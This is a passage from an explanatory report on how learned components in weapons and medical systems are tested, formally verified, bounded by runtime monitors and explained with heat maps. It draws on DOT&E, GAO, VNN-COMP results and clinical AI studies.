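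One firing per run also gives weak evidence about the failure rate. By the calculation for failure-free tests, 13 successful firings are compatible with a failure rate of up to 21%. If run 9 fails, the testers can't tell without more runs whether the cause was the distance, the fog, the camouflage or some combination.

Pairwise testing suits faults that one or two known conditions trigger. A learned component may depend on something missing from the table, as the pneumonia networks depended on hospital markers. If the developers trained the turret's network on footage from the test range, where every drone flies in over the same ridge, the network might do well in all 13 runs partly because it relies on the ridge. The manual's remedy is to measure how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the place of use, which helps with differences that somebody thought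 to measure.

### Checking the simulation

Simulation can help with the coverage problem because a computer can run all 729 combinations thousands of times, but the simulation also needs testing. DOT&E accepts that live testing across all combat scenarios is not feasible and that simulation has to fill some of the gap.

Testers distinguish three steps. Verification checks that the simulation's software does what its designers intended. Validation compares the simulation's predictions with the real world. Accreditation is an official decision to accept the simulation for a particular purpose, so a simulation accredited for predicting a missile's path may still be useless for testing a camera.

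For the turret, testers could choose some of the 13 runs, record the simulation's predictions, and then carry out the runs on the range. A small live test like this can show that a simulation is wrong more easily than it can confirm that it is right. Suppose the simulation predicts that the turret will detect 90% of drones in some condition. If the real turret detects 14 of 20, the simulation is probably too optimistic, because a true rate of 90% would give a result that low only about 1% of the time. If the turret detects 17 of 20, the result is consistent with the prediction, but also with any true rate from about 62% to 97%.

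When a weapon has a learned component, testers also have to compare the network's output on real and simulated footage of the same scene, in case the network relies on some quirk of the simulated images.

Simulation is most useful for conditions that testers can't reproduce live, but its validation is weakest there because they have no live results to compare it with. The F-35 fighter's operational test relied on the Joint Simulation Environment because testers could not reproduce dense enemy defences in the open air. According to DOT&E, this simulation made an adequate test possible. It probably produced better evidence than a handful of flights against a few stand-in radars. But testers can't compare its densest scenarios directly with live flights, so they have to validate its parts and argue that the parts behave correctly together.

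The necessary data are often missing. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* reports that recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two enemy threat models validated by the intelligence community. It adds that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the US can produce validated, detailed models of them. In the 2025 fiscal year, DOT&E approved 87 test plans and 28 overall test strategies. It rejected one of each, both for a lack of resources to verify, validate and accredit the simulations.

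### Enemies and bystanders

Range tests need targets, and even good imitations of known weapons are scarce. DOT&E reports that the US Army has no fighter aircraft of its own to represent enemy aircraft when it tests air-defence sensors, and that the Navy lacks a moving target that accurately represents a diesel-electric submarine. Safety rules, security, cost and logistics restrict what testers can do with the targets they have.

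More funding could fix many of these shortages, but it can't provide a real enemy who adapts. A team playing the enemy can try paint, nets and decoys against the turret for a few weeks. Real opponents would start after the test had ended and have months to see which tricks kept their drones alive and copy them. An operational test can show that the turret resists the tricks the team thought of, and perhaps how quickly its performance falls as the team learns, but it can't give a failure rate for a future war.

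Testers also cannot put real civilians or friendly troops in the line of fire. They can partly work around this by testing identification separately from firing. US ranges use Open-Air Battle Shaping, which combines live aircraft and ground systems with simulated weapons, and a computer calculates the effect of each shot. With a similar arrangement, people could walk or drive in front of the turret while it recorded whom it would have fired at.

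This is useful evidence about the classifier, much better than photographs. But the people in such a test know they are safe, and they follow a plan. Frightened civilians might run towards a soldier, hide among fighters or carry tools that look like weapons. The testers also decide how many of the people are hostile, so the share of alarms that are correct in the test is a poor guide to the share in a town where almost everyone is harmless.

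### What the public can see

Few test results for learned fire control are public. The accuracy figures given earlier for the US Air Force's experimental target recogniser and the Pentagon's Maven system did not come from published operational tests.

DOT&E does publish totals for weapons in general. They do not separate learned components from hand-written ones.

| | 2025 fiscal year | Previous nine years |
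|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Operationally suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

"Suitable" covers matters such as reliability, safety and training. With so few systems, chance could easily explain the drop in effectiveness. But the totals show that operational tests find serious problems in weapons even after years of development, which is a good reason to run the tests.

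The office judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4, much as in earlier years. One reason for the shortfalls was that the tested system differed from the one troops would receive. Retraining a neural network after the test is enough to create such a difference.

The electronic sight on the US Army's new squad rifle and machine gun is one item in the report that looks relevant. Soldier Systems Daily's *DOT&E Report on Next Generation Squad Weapons, Ammunition and Fire Control* (2026) says that the weapons and the sight have left operational-test oversight, and that results on the ammunition's lethality go into a classified report. The article gives no performance figures for the sight. It also does not establish that the sight contains a learned component, and a computerised sight can work without one, using a rangefinder and ballistic equations.

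Outsiders cannot tell what share of results is secret, but the public share shrank in 2026. POGO (2026), a group that campaigns for government oversight, reports that on 30 July the test office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports. The files were still at their old addresses on 17 August, and the group has posted copies. According to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), readers now need a Defense Department access card to read the reports. An official said access was restricted because adversaries could use AI to assemble detailed profiles of US weaknesses from them.

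The concern is reasonable, since a list of conditions in which a recogniser fails would help anyone trying to evade it. But Congress already requires the office to submit an unclassified version of any classified or restricted report, as Warren and Norcross (2026), two Democratic members of the armed services committees, pointed out in a letter to the defence secretary. Without that version, people outside the Pentagon have to rely on the word of the organisation that bought the weapon.

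### Old policies and fewer testers

The test rules are also based on slower engineering methods. In December 2025, GAO compared Pentagon test policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using detailed digital models, and collecting users' opinions throughout. The policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices. The policies for major weapons and for the "middle tier", a fast track for prototypes and quick fielding, largely omitted them, although these two routes account for most weapons spending.

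A single large test near the end of development suits a weapon that then stays the same, but it works poorly for a neural network, which developers may retrain many times before and after the test. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. In August 2026, Warren and Norcross wrote that the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of the 13.

The Pentagon cut back the office that independently checks the tests. In *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, Hegseth (2025) said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Operational testing continues because the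 armed services keep their own test teams, but the cuts leave fewer people outside the services who can spot a weak test plan or an optimistic conclusion.

The tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published in June, show how far the office shrank.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), then 45 (January 2026) |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 (2024) | 173 (2025) |

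Other counts of the posts before the cut range from 82 to 126, partly because sources may count different things. The loss of oversight is somewhat smaller than the shorter list suggests, since DOT&E merged some entries as well as dropping programmes. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes in fields they did not know, or both. They thought this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

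The Pentagon gave GAO technical comments on the June report but no formal rebuttal. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the test office missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts had affected testing. In June the office was still analysing its workload. It has said it needs more expertise in software and data analysis to measure the risks of AI-enabled systems.

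Fast-track programmes, known as middle-tier efforts, get the least independent scrutiny. In February 2026, about 15 of roughly 110 were on the oversight list, according to GAO figures cited by Warren and Norcross. The law does not explicitly put this route under the test office, and staff there told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. GAO did not report that any service had done so. In a November 2025 memo, the Pentagon set out plans to speed up development, which include less test oversight and simpler test requirements. GAO also wants weapons to reach troops sooner, but by involving testers earlier. If a weapon has a learned component, testers could then examine the training data before developers use them to build a network.

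## Mathematical proofs about networks, and limits enforced by other software

Every test described so far covers only some of the possible inputs. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set, even an infinite one. Such proofs are possible because a trained network is a fixed formula. The hard part is finding a condition that is worth proving and that a computer can prove in a reasonable time.

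### Small changes that alter the answer

The condition researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input *x*, within distance *e*, if it gives the same class to every input *x′* whose numbers each differ from those of *x* by at most *e*:

*if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ e for every i, then class(x′) = class(x)*

For an image, the numbers are pixel brightnesses. Researchers often set *e* to one or two levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a change too small to notice.

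Many networks fail even this test. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. According to *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving*, people can alter any given image this way with changes too small to see.

A simplified case shows how such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a network's score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, every weight is +0.1 or −0.1, and each pixel may change by 0.01. Random changes mostly cancel out and move the score by about 0.1. If someone matches the direction of each change to the sign of that pixel's weight, the changes add up and the score moves by 10. Real networks are more complicated, but the same thing happens, so a network can pass a million tests with random noise and still fail on deliberately chosen noise of the same size.

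For medical images, *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) considers the chance that a realistic disturbance changes the network's answer a more practical measure than the worst case. The worst case matters more for a target recogniser because an enemy, unlike a disease, can search for it. However, an enemy can rarely adjust individual pixels, and is more likely to do something like paint a stripe on a vehicle. The stripe changes some pixels a lot and most not at all, so a proof that covers changes of up to two intensity levels in every pixel does not cover it.

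### A proof by hand

Interval propagation is the simplest way to prove local robustness. The verifier (the program that searches for a proof) replaces each input with a range of values, then computes a range for every value the network calculates from them.

For example, a tiny network might have two inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, and one hidden unit. The hidden unit calculates 2*x₁* − *x₂* and applies a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The network then subtracts 0.4 and outputs "target" if the result is positive. The original input is *x₁* = 0.5 and *x₂* = 0.2, and *e* is 0.1, so *x₁* can range from 0.4 to 0.6 and *x₂* from 0.1 to 0.3.

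| Step | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| 2*x₁* − *x₂* | 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 |
| After the ReLU | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| After subtracting 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The score is positive throughout, so the class cannot change. A few lines of arithmetic have covered infinitely many inputs. If *e* were 0.15, the input *x₁* = *x₂* = 0.35 would produce the lowest score, −0.05, so the claim would be false and the proof would fail.

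Interval propagation can also fail to prove a true claim. Add a second hidden unit, ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*), and let the score be the first unit minus the second minus 0.3. With the original ranges, the second unit lies in [0.1, 0.5], so the method puts the score between −0.3 and 0.7, which does not prove the claim. But (2*x₁* − *x₂*) − (*x₁* − *x₂*) = *x₁*, so the true score is *x₁* − 0.3, which lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The method's lower bound is too low because it combines the first unit's lowest value with the second unit's highest, although no single input produces both.

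Better verifiers pass formulas from layer to layer instead of just ranges, so that terms can cancel. If that is not enough, they split the problem into cases, because a ReLU is linear once the sign of its input is fixed. But *n* units can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that verifiers that examine every case scale badly, while those that approximate often fail to prove robustness in deep networks.

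### Aircraft that must not collide

The founding case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers had a table of more than 2 gigabytes that turned the positions and speeds of two aircraft into advice, and they explored replacing it with 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers (a distance, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier certification methods included simulating 1.5 million encounters, but this cannot rule out a fault in a case that was not simulated.

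In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of these networks. Each network has 300 ReLU units with two cases each, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations (a 91-digit number), too many to check one by one. Their program starts from a trial solution that may break some of the ReLU rules, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only when repeated repairs fail. In practice, it did not have to split most of the units.

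The group checked ten properties. It proved for 42 networks that, in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict". Another property took more than four days of computing to prove for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. One search found an input for which a network's advice contradicted the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the plan was to retrain the network.

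For 35 networks, the program also found violations of a rule that "clear of conflict" should never score worst when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. People then judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The rule was therefore wrong, even though the inputs were five numbers with a plain physical meaning. The proofs also did not show that aircraft following the advice would not collide, which requires a model of how they fly.

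### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and there were 13 tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table shows how the 2026 winner did on four sets of questions. A counterexample is an input that breaks the stated condition.

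| Network | Weights | Questions | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| VGG16, a classifier of ordinary photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| German traffic signs | 1 to 2 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Distance to a vehicle in artificial images | 0.5 to 68 million | 21 | 8 | 12 |

Each ACAS Xu question had a time limit of 116 seconds, although some had originally taken days or never finished. After every retraining, a developer could therefore repeat the whole set within six hours, which nobody could do with a clinical trial or a live-fire test.

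The VGG16 result is less impressive than the network's size suggests. Some of its conditions allowed changes to a single pixel, and others allowed changes to all 150,528. A verifier can handle a huge network if the permitted changes are so small that few ReLU units can switch between their two cases. The traffic-sign networks are about a hundred times smaller, but the winner proved none of their 45 conditions and found counterexamples for most.

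The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions (94%) in the main part of the competition. Many of those questions came from the competing teams, so this percentage does not measure how provable networks are in general. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are particularly difficult to prove things about. The competition's image transformers had two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights, and were about 60% accurate. The language models that now suggest diagnoses are many thousands of times larger.

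Developers can make proofs easier by training a network for robustness, but accuracy may suffer. One network in the competition was trained to sort small photographs into ten categories while withstanding changes of two brightness levels. It classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and for 66.0% its answer was both correct and provably stable. For a network of the same design trained to withstand eight levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A hospital with no attacker to fear would have no good reason to accept such a loss. A weapon designer might accept some loss of accuracy, but hardly this much. The review of automated driving cites researchers who achieved robustness without losing accuracy, so the trade-off may not be inevitable.

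The verifiers contain mistakes. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists depends on a complicated program being correct. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up gave no such answers, even though a coding model wrote it in two months. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows that an attacker could exploit errors in earlier programs that certify robustness, and presents one whose code has been proved correct. In the long term, the competition's organisers want verifiers to output their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

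A proof also applies only to the exact network that the verifier checked. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computer chips round numbers. Rounding matters more when developers compress a network to fit a small computer, such as one on a weapon. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, modelled the rounding of one layer's weights to 8 bits in a network that classifies handwritten digits. They proved that the answer would stay correct for 69 of 100 images and left the other 31 unresolved. An earlier method proved this for 13.

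### Proofs about medical images

Exact proofs exist for medical networks, but the networks are tiny. In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam tested classifiers of chest X-rays and skin lesions on images of 28 × 28 pixels. That is 784 pixels, while a mammogram has millions. Using two verifiers, they settled all but three of 320 questions about local robustness.

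They compared noise that varies from pixel to pixel with a change in brightness that affects the whole image equally, as a different exposure might. For one pneumonia network, the two verifiers together reported 23 counterexamples for brightness and one for noise, but the brightness shifts were five and ten levels, while the noise never exceeded five. At equal strength, noise is at least as hard a test, because a uniform shift of five levels is one of the patterns that noise of five levels allows. The comparison is still useful because an exposure setting can plausibly brighten a whole image by ten levels, whereas no scanner changes every pixel in the worst possible direction.

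Three-dimensional scans are harder to analyse, particularly when the network outlines an organ, because it must then classify every point. Even a coarse scan of 32 × 32 × 32 points requires 32,768 classifications. *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars* (Stuart and Duggirala, 2025) analysed a network that outlines kidneys and found that altering less than 3% of the points could change up to 20% of the result. The method partly relies on over-approximations, so the true effect may be smaller.

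For larger networks, researchers replace the proof with a statistical bound from random testing. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) did this for a lung X-ray network with 14.8 million weights and images of 512 × 512 pixels. It found with 99.7% confidence that the output stays within a calculated range for at least 99.9% of randomly altered images. That may be good enough for scanner noise, but not against an enemy who chooses the alterations deliberately.

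A third approach is randomised smoothing, in which the software classifies many noisy copies of an image and reports the most common answer. Mathematicians can calculate how much the original image would have to change before that answer changed. *CalCErt* (2026) cites recent uses of this method on medical images.

### Nobody can define a tumour

A proof of local robustness shows that a network's answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. For example, a network that answered "healthy" to every mammogram would be perfectly robust, because no change to the image would change its answer.

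To prove that a network detects tumours correctly, someone would have to define in terms of pixels which images show a tumour. *Generate and Verify* (2020) argues that most of the properties people want from a system that interprets images cannot be specified formally. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) illustrates the difficulty with a pedestrian, whose definition might mention a head, a torso, arms and legs. Each of those parts would also need a definition, and none has one in pixels. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) observes that researchers largely resort to properties such as local robustness, which do not require them to describe a set of images.

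"Hostile vehicle" is harder to define than "tumour". A pathologist can examine tissue and settle whether a lump was cancer, but no definition in terms of pixels could distinguish a lorry carrying ammunition from an identical one carrying flour.

A partial answer is to define the condition through a simulator, because the contents of each simulated scene are known. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) proposed proving that a network is right about every scene a simulator could generate, instead of testing it on a sample. The 2026 competition applied a similar idea to artificial images of vehicles. A generator network draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, a second network estimates the distance, and the verifier checks that the two agree. This can prove correctness only for images that the generator can draw, which may not include a real vehicle under a camouflage net. Even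 for the artificial images, the winner found more counterexamples than proofs.

Proofs are more useful when the inputs have a physical meaning, as in ACAS Xu. If a network classified radar tracks by speed, height and course, engineers could try to prove that it never labels an object as a missile below a certain speed. They would still have to choose the right speed, and the proof would not cover an airliner flying faster than that.

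### Rules around the network

Engineers can limit what a network is able to do instead of proving that it is right. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001. Engineers have since applied it to flight control and spacecraft. A complex component normally runs the system, and a simple monitor hands control to a simple, verified fallback when the system nears the edge of its safe range. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as restricting the learned part's authority without trying to make that part fully verifiable.

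In the imaginary anti-drone turret discussed earlier, a small program between the network and the trigger could block every shot that breaks a written rule, such as a ban on firing in certain directions. Such rules are much easier to check than a network. If the turret measures its direction in tenths of a degree, through a full circle and from the horizon to straight up, it can point in 3,600 × 901, or about 3.2 million, directions. A computer can test the no-fire rule for every one of them.

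| Limit | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| No-fire sectors | Shots towards a hospital or barracks, whatever the network reports | A wrong identification in a permitted direction |
| Time and area limits | Firing after the mission ends or outside the assigned area | A civilian aircraft that enters the area during the mission |
| Input checks | Decisions based on a blank, frozen or overexposed picture | A clear picture of an unfamiliar or disguised object |
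| Fallback to holding fire | Firing on the network's advice after a sensor fails | An attack that arrives while the gun is silent |

These limits reduce opportunities for error without making the network more accurate. Suppose 1,000 harmless objects pass the turret in a year and the network labels 1% of them, or ten, as enemy drones. If the rules forbid firing at 600 of the 1,000 objects, the turret could still fire at about four of the mislabeled ones, and only the soldier who gives permission to fire can prevent that.

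More software cannot easily catch the remaining errors because, as *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out, the correct answer isn't available while the system is running. A monitor can only look for signs of an error, such as a disagreement between two sensors, a result that contradicts general knowledge (a hovering tank), or an object classified as a bird in one frame and a drone in the next. These checks catch inconsistent mistakes. They wouldn't catch a friendly drone being classified as an enemy's if both sides use the same model of drone, because it would look like an enemy drone to every sensor in every frame.

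Limits could also help with retraining, which invalidates earlier tests of a network. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes this design as attractive because the safety argument depends on the monitor, so developers can change the learned part without repeating the argument. But the paper warns that a common way of certifying such systems violates the conditions this requires. A rule that depends on the network, such as "never fire at anything labelled as an ambulance", loses the benefit because it does nothing if the network mislabels the ambulance. A no-fire sector avoids this problem because it depends on the gun's own direction sensor.

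A monitor can also be so cautious that it keeps the system from doing its job. If a monitor stopped a turret from firing whenever the light was poor, it would be easy to defend in a safety review, but the turret would be useless at night. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) calls the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck in autonomous vehicles.

Limits enforced by other software also depend on having a safe fallback. When the software in the Swedish MASAI breast screening trial failed to process an examination, two radiologists read it, as they would have without the software. A driverless car can often pull over. But when a ship detects what may be a missile three minutes away, holding fire may kill the crew, and firing may kill the passengers of a misidentified aircraft. No simple rule can determine which action is safe unless the software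 also identifies the object correctly.

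## Explanations and confidence scores

No proof can show that a network has identified a tumour or a hostile vehicle correctly, so people who use networks often ask for the reasons behind an answer, or at least an estimate of how likely it is to be right. Software can easily supply both, but it is much harder to establish that the stated reasons produced the answer and that the estimate is accurate.

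### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers used hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network made the best predictions. In a student presentation on the project, Verma and Gill (2021) give the network's AUC as 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

Another program learned if-then rules from patient data, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Rich Caruana, one of the researchers, explains the contradiction in slides from a later talk (Caruana, 2017). Asthmatics tended to seek help sooner, and hospitals treated them aggressively, often in intensive care, so they died less often than other patients. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern. If doctors had used it to decide whom to send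 home, asthmatics could have lost the care that was keeping them alive. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team therefore didn't use the network, although it was accurate on test data. They used logistic regression instead, whose weight for asthma they could easily adjust.

More testing on stored data would not have exposed the problem, because the asthmatics in the test data had also received intensive care. Validation at other hospitals would also have missed it if they treated asthmatics the same way. A randomised trial could have found it, but only by sending asthmatics home. Reading the rules was cheaper and harmed nobody, which makes this case a strong argument for readable models.

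Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, later tried to make such models more accurate. They used a generalised additive model, which in its basic form calculates the probability of death *p* from

*ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …*

Each *x* is one fact about the patient, such as age, and training finds a curve *f* for it. Doctors can look at each curve separately and correct any that makes no sense. The full version also has terms for some pairs of facts. According to a University of Pittsburgh notice for one of Caruana's talks, these models are often as accurate as the most complex ones.

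A readable model helps only if its reader knows what to expect. Any doctor would question the asthma rule, but a misleading curve for an obscure blood test might look plausible. The rule also didn't explain why asthmatics survived. It correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and the researchers had to realise that they were asking a different question.

### Explaining a model or replacing it

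The pneumonia team avoided the neural network, but developers more often keep the network and add a post-hoc explanation, using a second procedure after training to explain the network's answers. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that when lives or liberty are at stake, developers should instead build interpretable models, whose own calculations people can follow.

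Rudin's central argument is that a post-hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the network completely, nobody would need the network. If it matches the network 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. Even an explanation that always predicts the network's output can give the wrong reasons. Suppose a program uses age and criminal record to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation based on race might predict the program's output well, even though the program never used race.

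Rudin also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as ages and test results, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. In one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial product that uses more than 130 factors.

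Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require sellers to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Hospitals could reasonably demand such a report for a sepsis alarm, and navies for a classifier that uses a track's speed, height and course. The report would be less useful for mammograms or pictures of vehicles. Rudin accepts that deep networks have large advantages with images and that interpretability is harder to define for them, though some forms of interpretability can be built in without losing accuracy.

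The claim that explanations must be wrong is true, but less damaging than it sounds. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) points out that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either, and that scientists learn from models that are literally false. An approximate explanation can help a doctor predict how the output would change if the patient's data changed. This is a good defence of using explanations as a guide to a network's general behaviour, but it doesn't give the doctor a way to check whether an explanation is right for a particular patient.

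Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) object that highlighting part of an image does not show what the network used there. If software highlights a kidney on a scan, a doctor may assume that the network recognised the kidney, when it may have used something else in the same area. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) partly accept this objection but reply that the problem is smaller with health records. If the explanation names the patient's glucose level, the doctor knows exactly what that means and can judge whether it matters. A target recogniser that works from images has the same problem as the kidney scan.

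Developers are in a better position than doctors because they can examine thousands of explanations together. If many of them highlight the corner of the X-ray, developers have reason to suspect a shortcut such as the hospital markers described earlier. But Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which explanations could fail to reveal that a model relied on a spurious pattern, so developers can't assume that a shortcut will show up.

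### Reliability without reasons

Doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and surrounding tissue because they thought this would prevent cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. One argument drawn from these cases is that a hospital should choose the model that has proved most accurate, even if nobody can explain how it works, because a less accurate one would leave more patients undiagnosed.

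Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give this position a philosophical basis they call computational reliabilism, under which a doctor is justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They add that an explanation program does not solve the problem of opacity, because it is usually opaque itself. A user who accepts a heat map as a picture of how the network works has to trust a second program, and needs evidence that it is reliable too.

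They list four kinds of evidence for reliability:

- comparison with known solutions and with experimental data
- checks that the results do not depend on some peculiarity of the model
- a record of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts

A hospital can collect all four kinds of evidence for a mammography network. An armed force can run the comparisons and robustness checks for a target recogniser, but the system may have only a short record of use, and an enemy can change the conditions in which that record was built.

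The asthma case shows where this approach can go wrong. The neural network reliably predicted death under the usual care, but the team wanted to know who would survive with less care, and the network's accuracy didn't measure that. A reliabilist can fairly answer that nobody had tested the network for the second task. But the researchers noticed the difference between the two tasks only because they could read another model. Durán and Jongsma accept transparency as one more indicator of reliability, so the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest.

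They also distinguish believing a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable program reports that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis. Two doctors believe the program and want to keep the baby safe, but one gives antibiotics at once and the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Neither a better explanation nor more accuracy would settle which of them is right.

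Cinà and colleagues object to treating trials as a substitute for understanding. Trials are slow and expensive, and many fail, so it makes sense to discard an implausible model before exposing patients to it. They also note that hospitals allow only trained specialists to operate X-ray machines, because operators need to know how the machines can fail. These are good reasons to want readable models where they are as accurate as neural networks, but these arguments do not show that a hospital should reject a network that has done better in a good trial.

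### Heat maps

The usual explanation of an image classifier is a heat map, which colours the parts of the picture that most influenced the answer. The simplest version uses the gradient. If *S* is the network's score and *xᵢ* the brightness of pixel *i*, the map shows

*Eᵢ = ∂S / ∂xᵢ*

or how quickly the score changes when that pixel becomes slightly brighter. Other methods modify this calculation to make the map clearer.

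Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its behaviour should change completely.

| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
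|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes clearly |
| Grad-CAM, which uses the last layer of image features | Map changes clearly |
| Gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients | Object stays visible, although positive and negative influences are scrambled |
| Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM | Map hardly changes |

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until these had memorised more than 95% of the wrong answers. On new images, such networks do no better than guessing. Some explanation methods still highlighted the handwritten digit as if the network had recognised it.

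This can happen when a map is made by multiplying the gradient by the input. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel has the value 0. The product there is 0 whatever the network's weights are, so only the digit can appear on the map. A viewer sees a neat outline of the digit and concludes that the network has found it. Adebayo and colleagues got very similar pictures from an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the network.

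The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that passing the test is only a minimum requirement. A program that turned the network's weights into random static would pass, because its picture would change completely with the weights, but it would explain nothing. The results also depend on the images used, according to work by Yona and Greenfeld described in *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022). Developers can also design a method to pass the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents a version of the multiplication method in which the object largely disappears when the weights are random.

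Even a faithful saliency map shows only which parts of an image the network used, not how it used them. In an example from Rudin, the map of the evidence that a picture shows a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map for a flute.

Another test is whether heat maps highlight the areas that doctors consider important. Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared heat maps from seven methods with outlines that radiologists drew on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven located disease significantly worse than a human expert did. The gap between Grad-CAM and the expert was largest for small findings and those with complicated shapes. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, concluded that heat maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions" (Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*).

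Some networks do better. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an average overlap of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines on 912 images. Overlap here is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 would be a perfect match. The most intense point of the map was inside the tumour in about 91% of cases.

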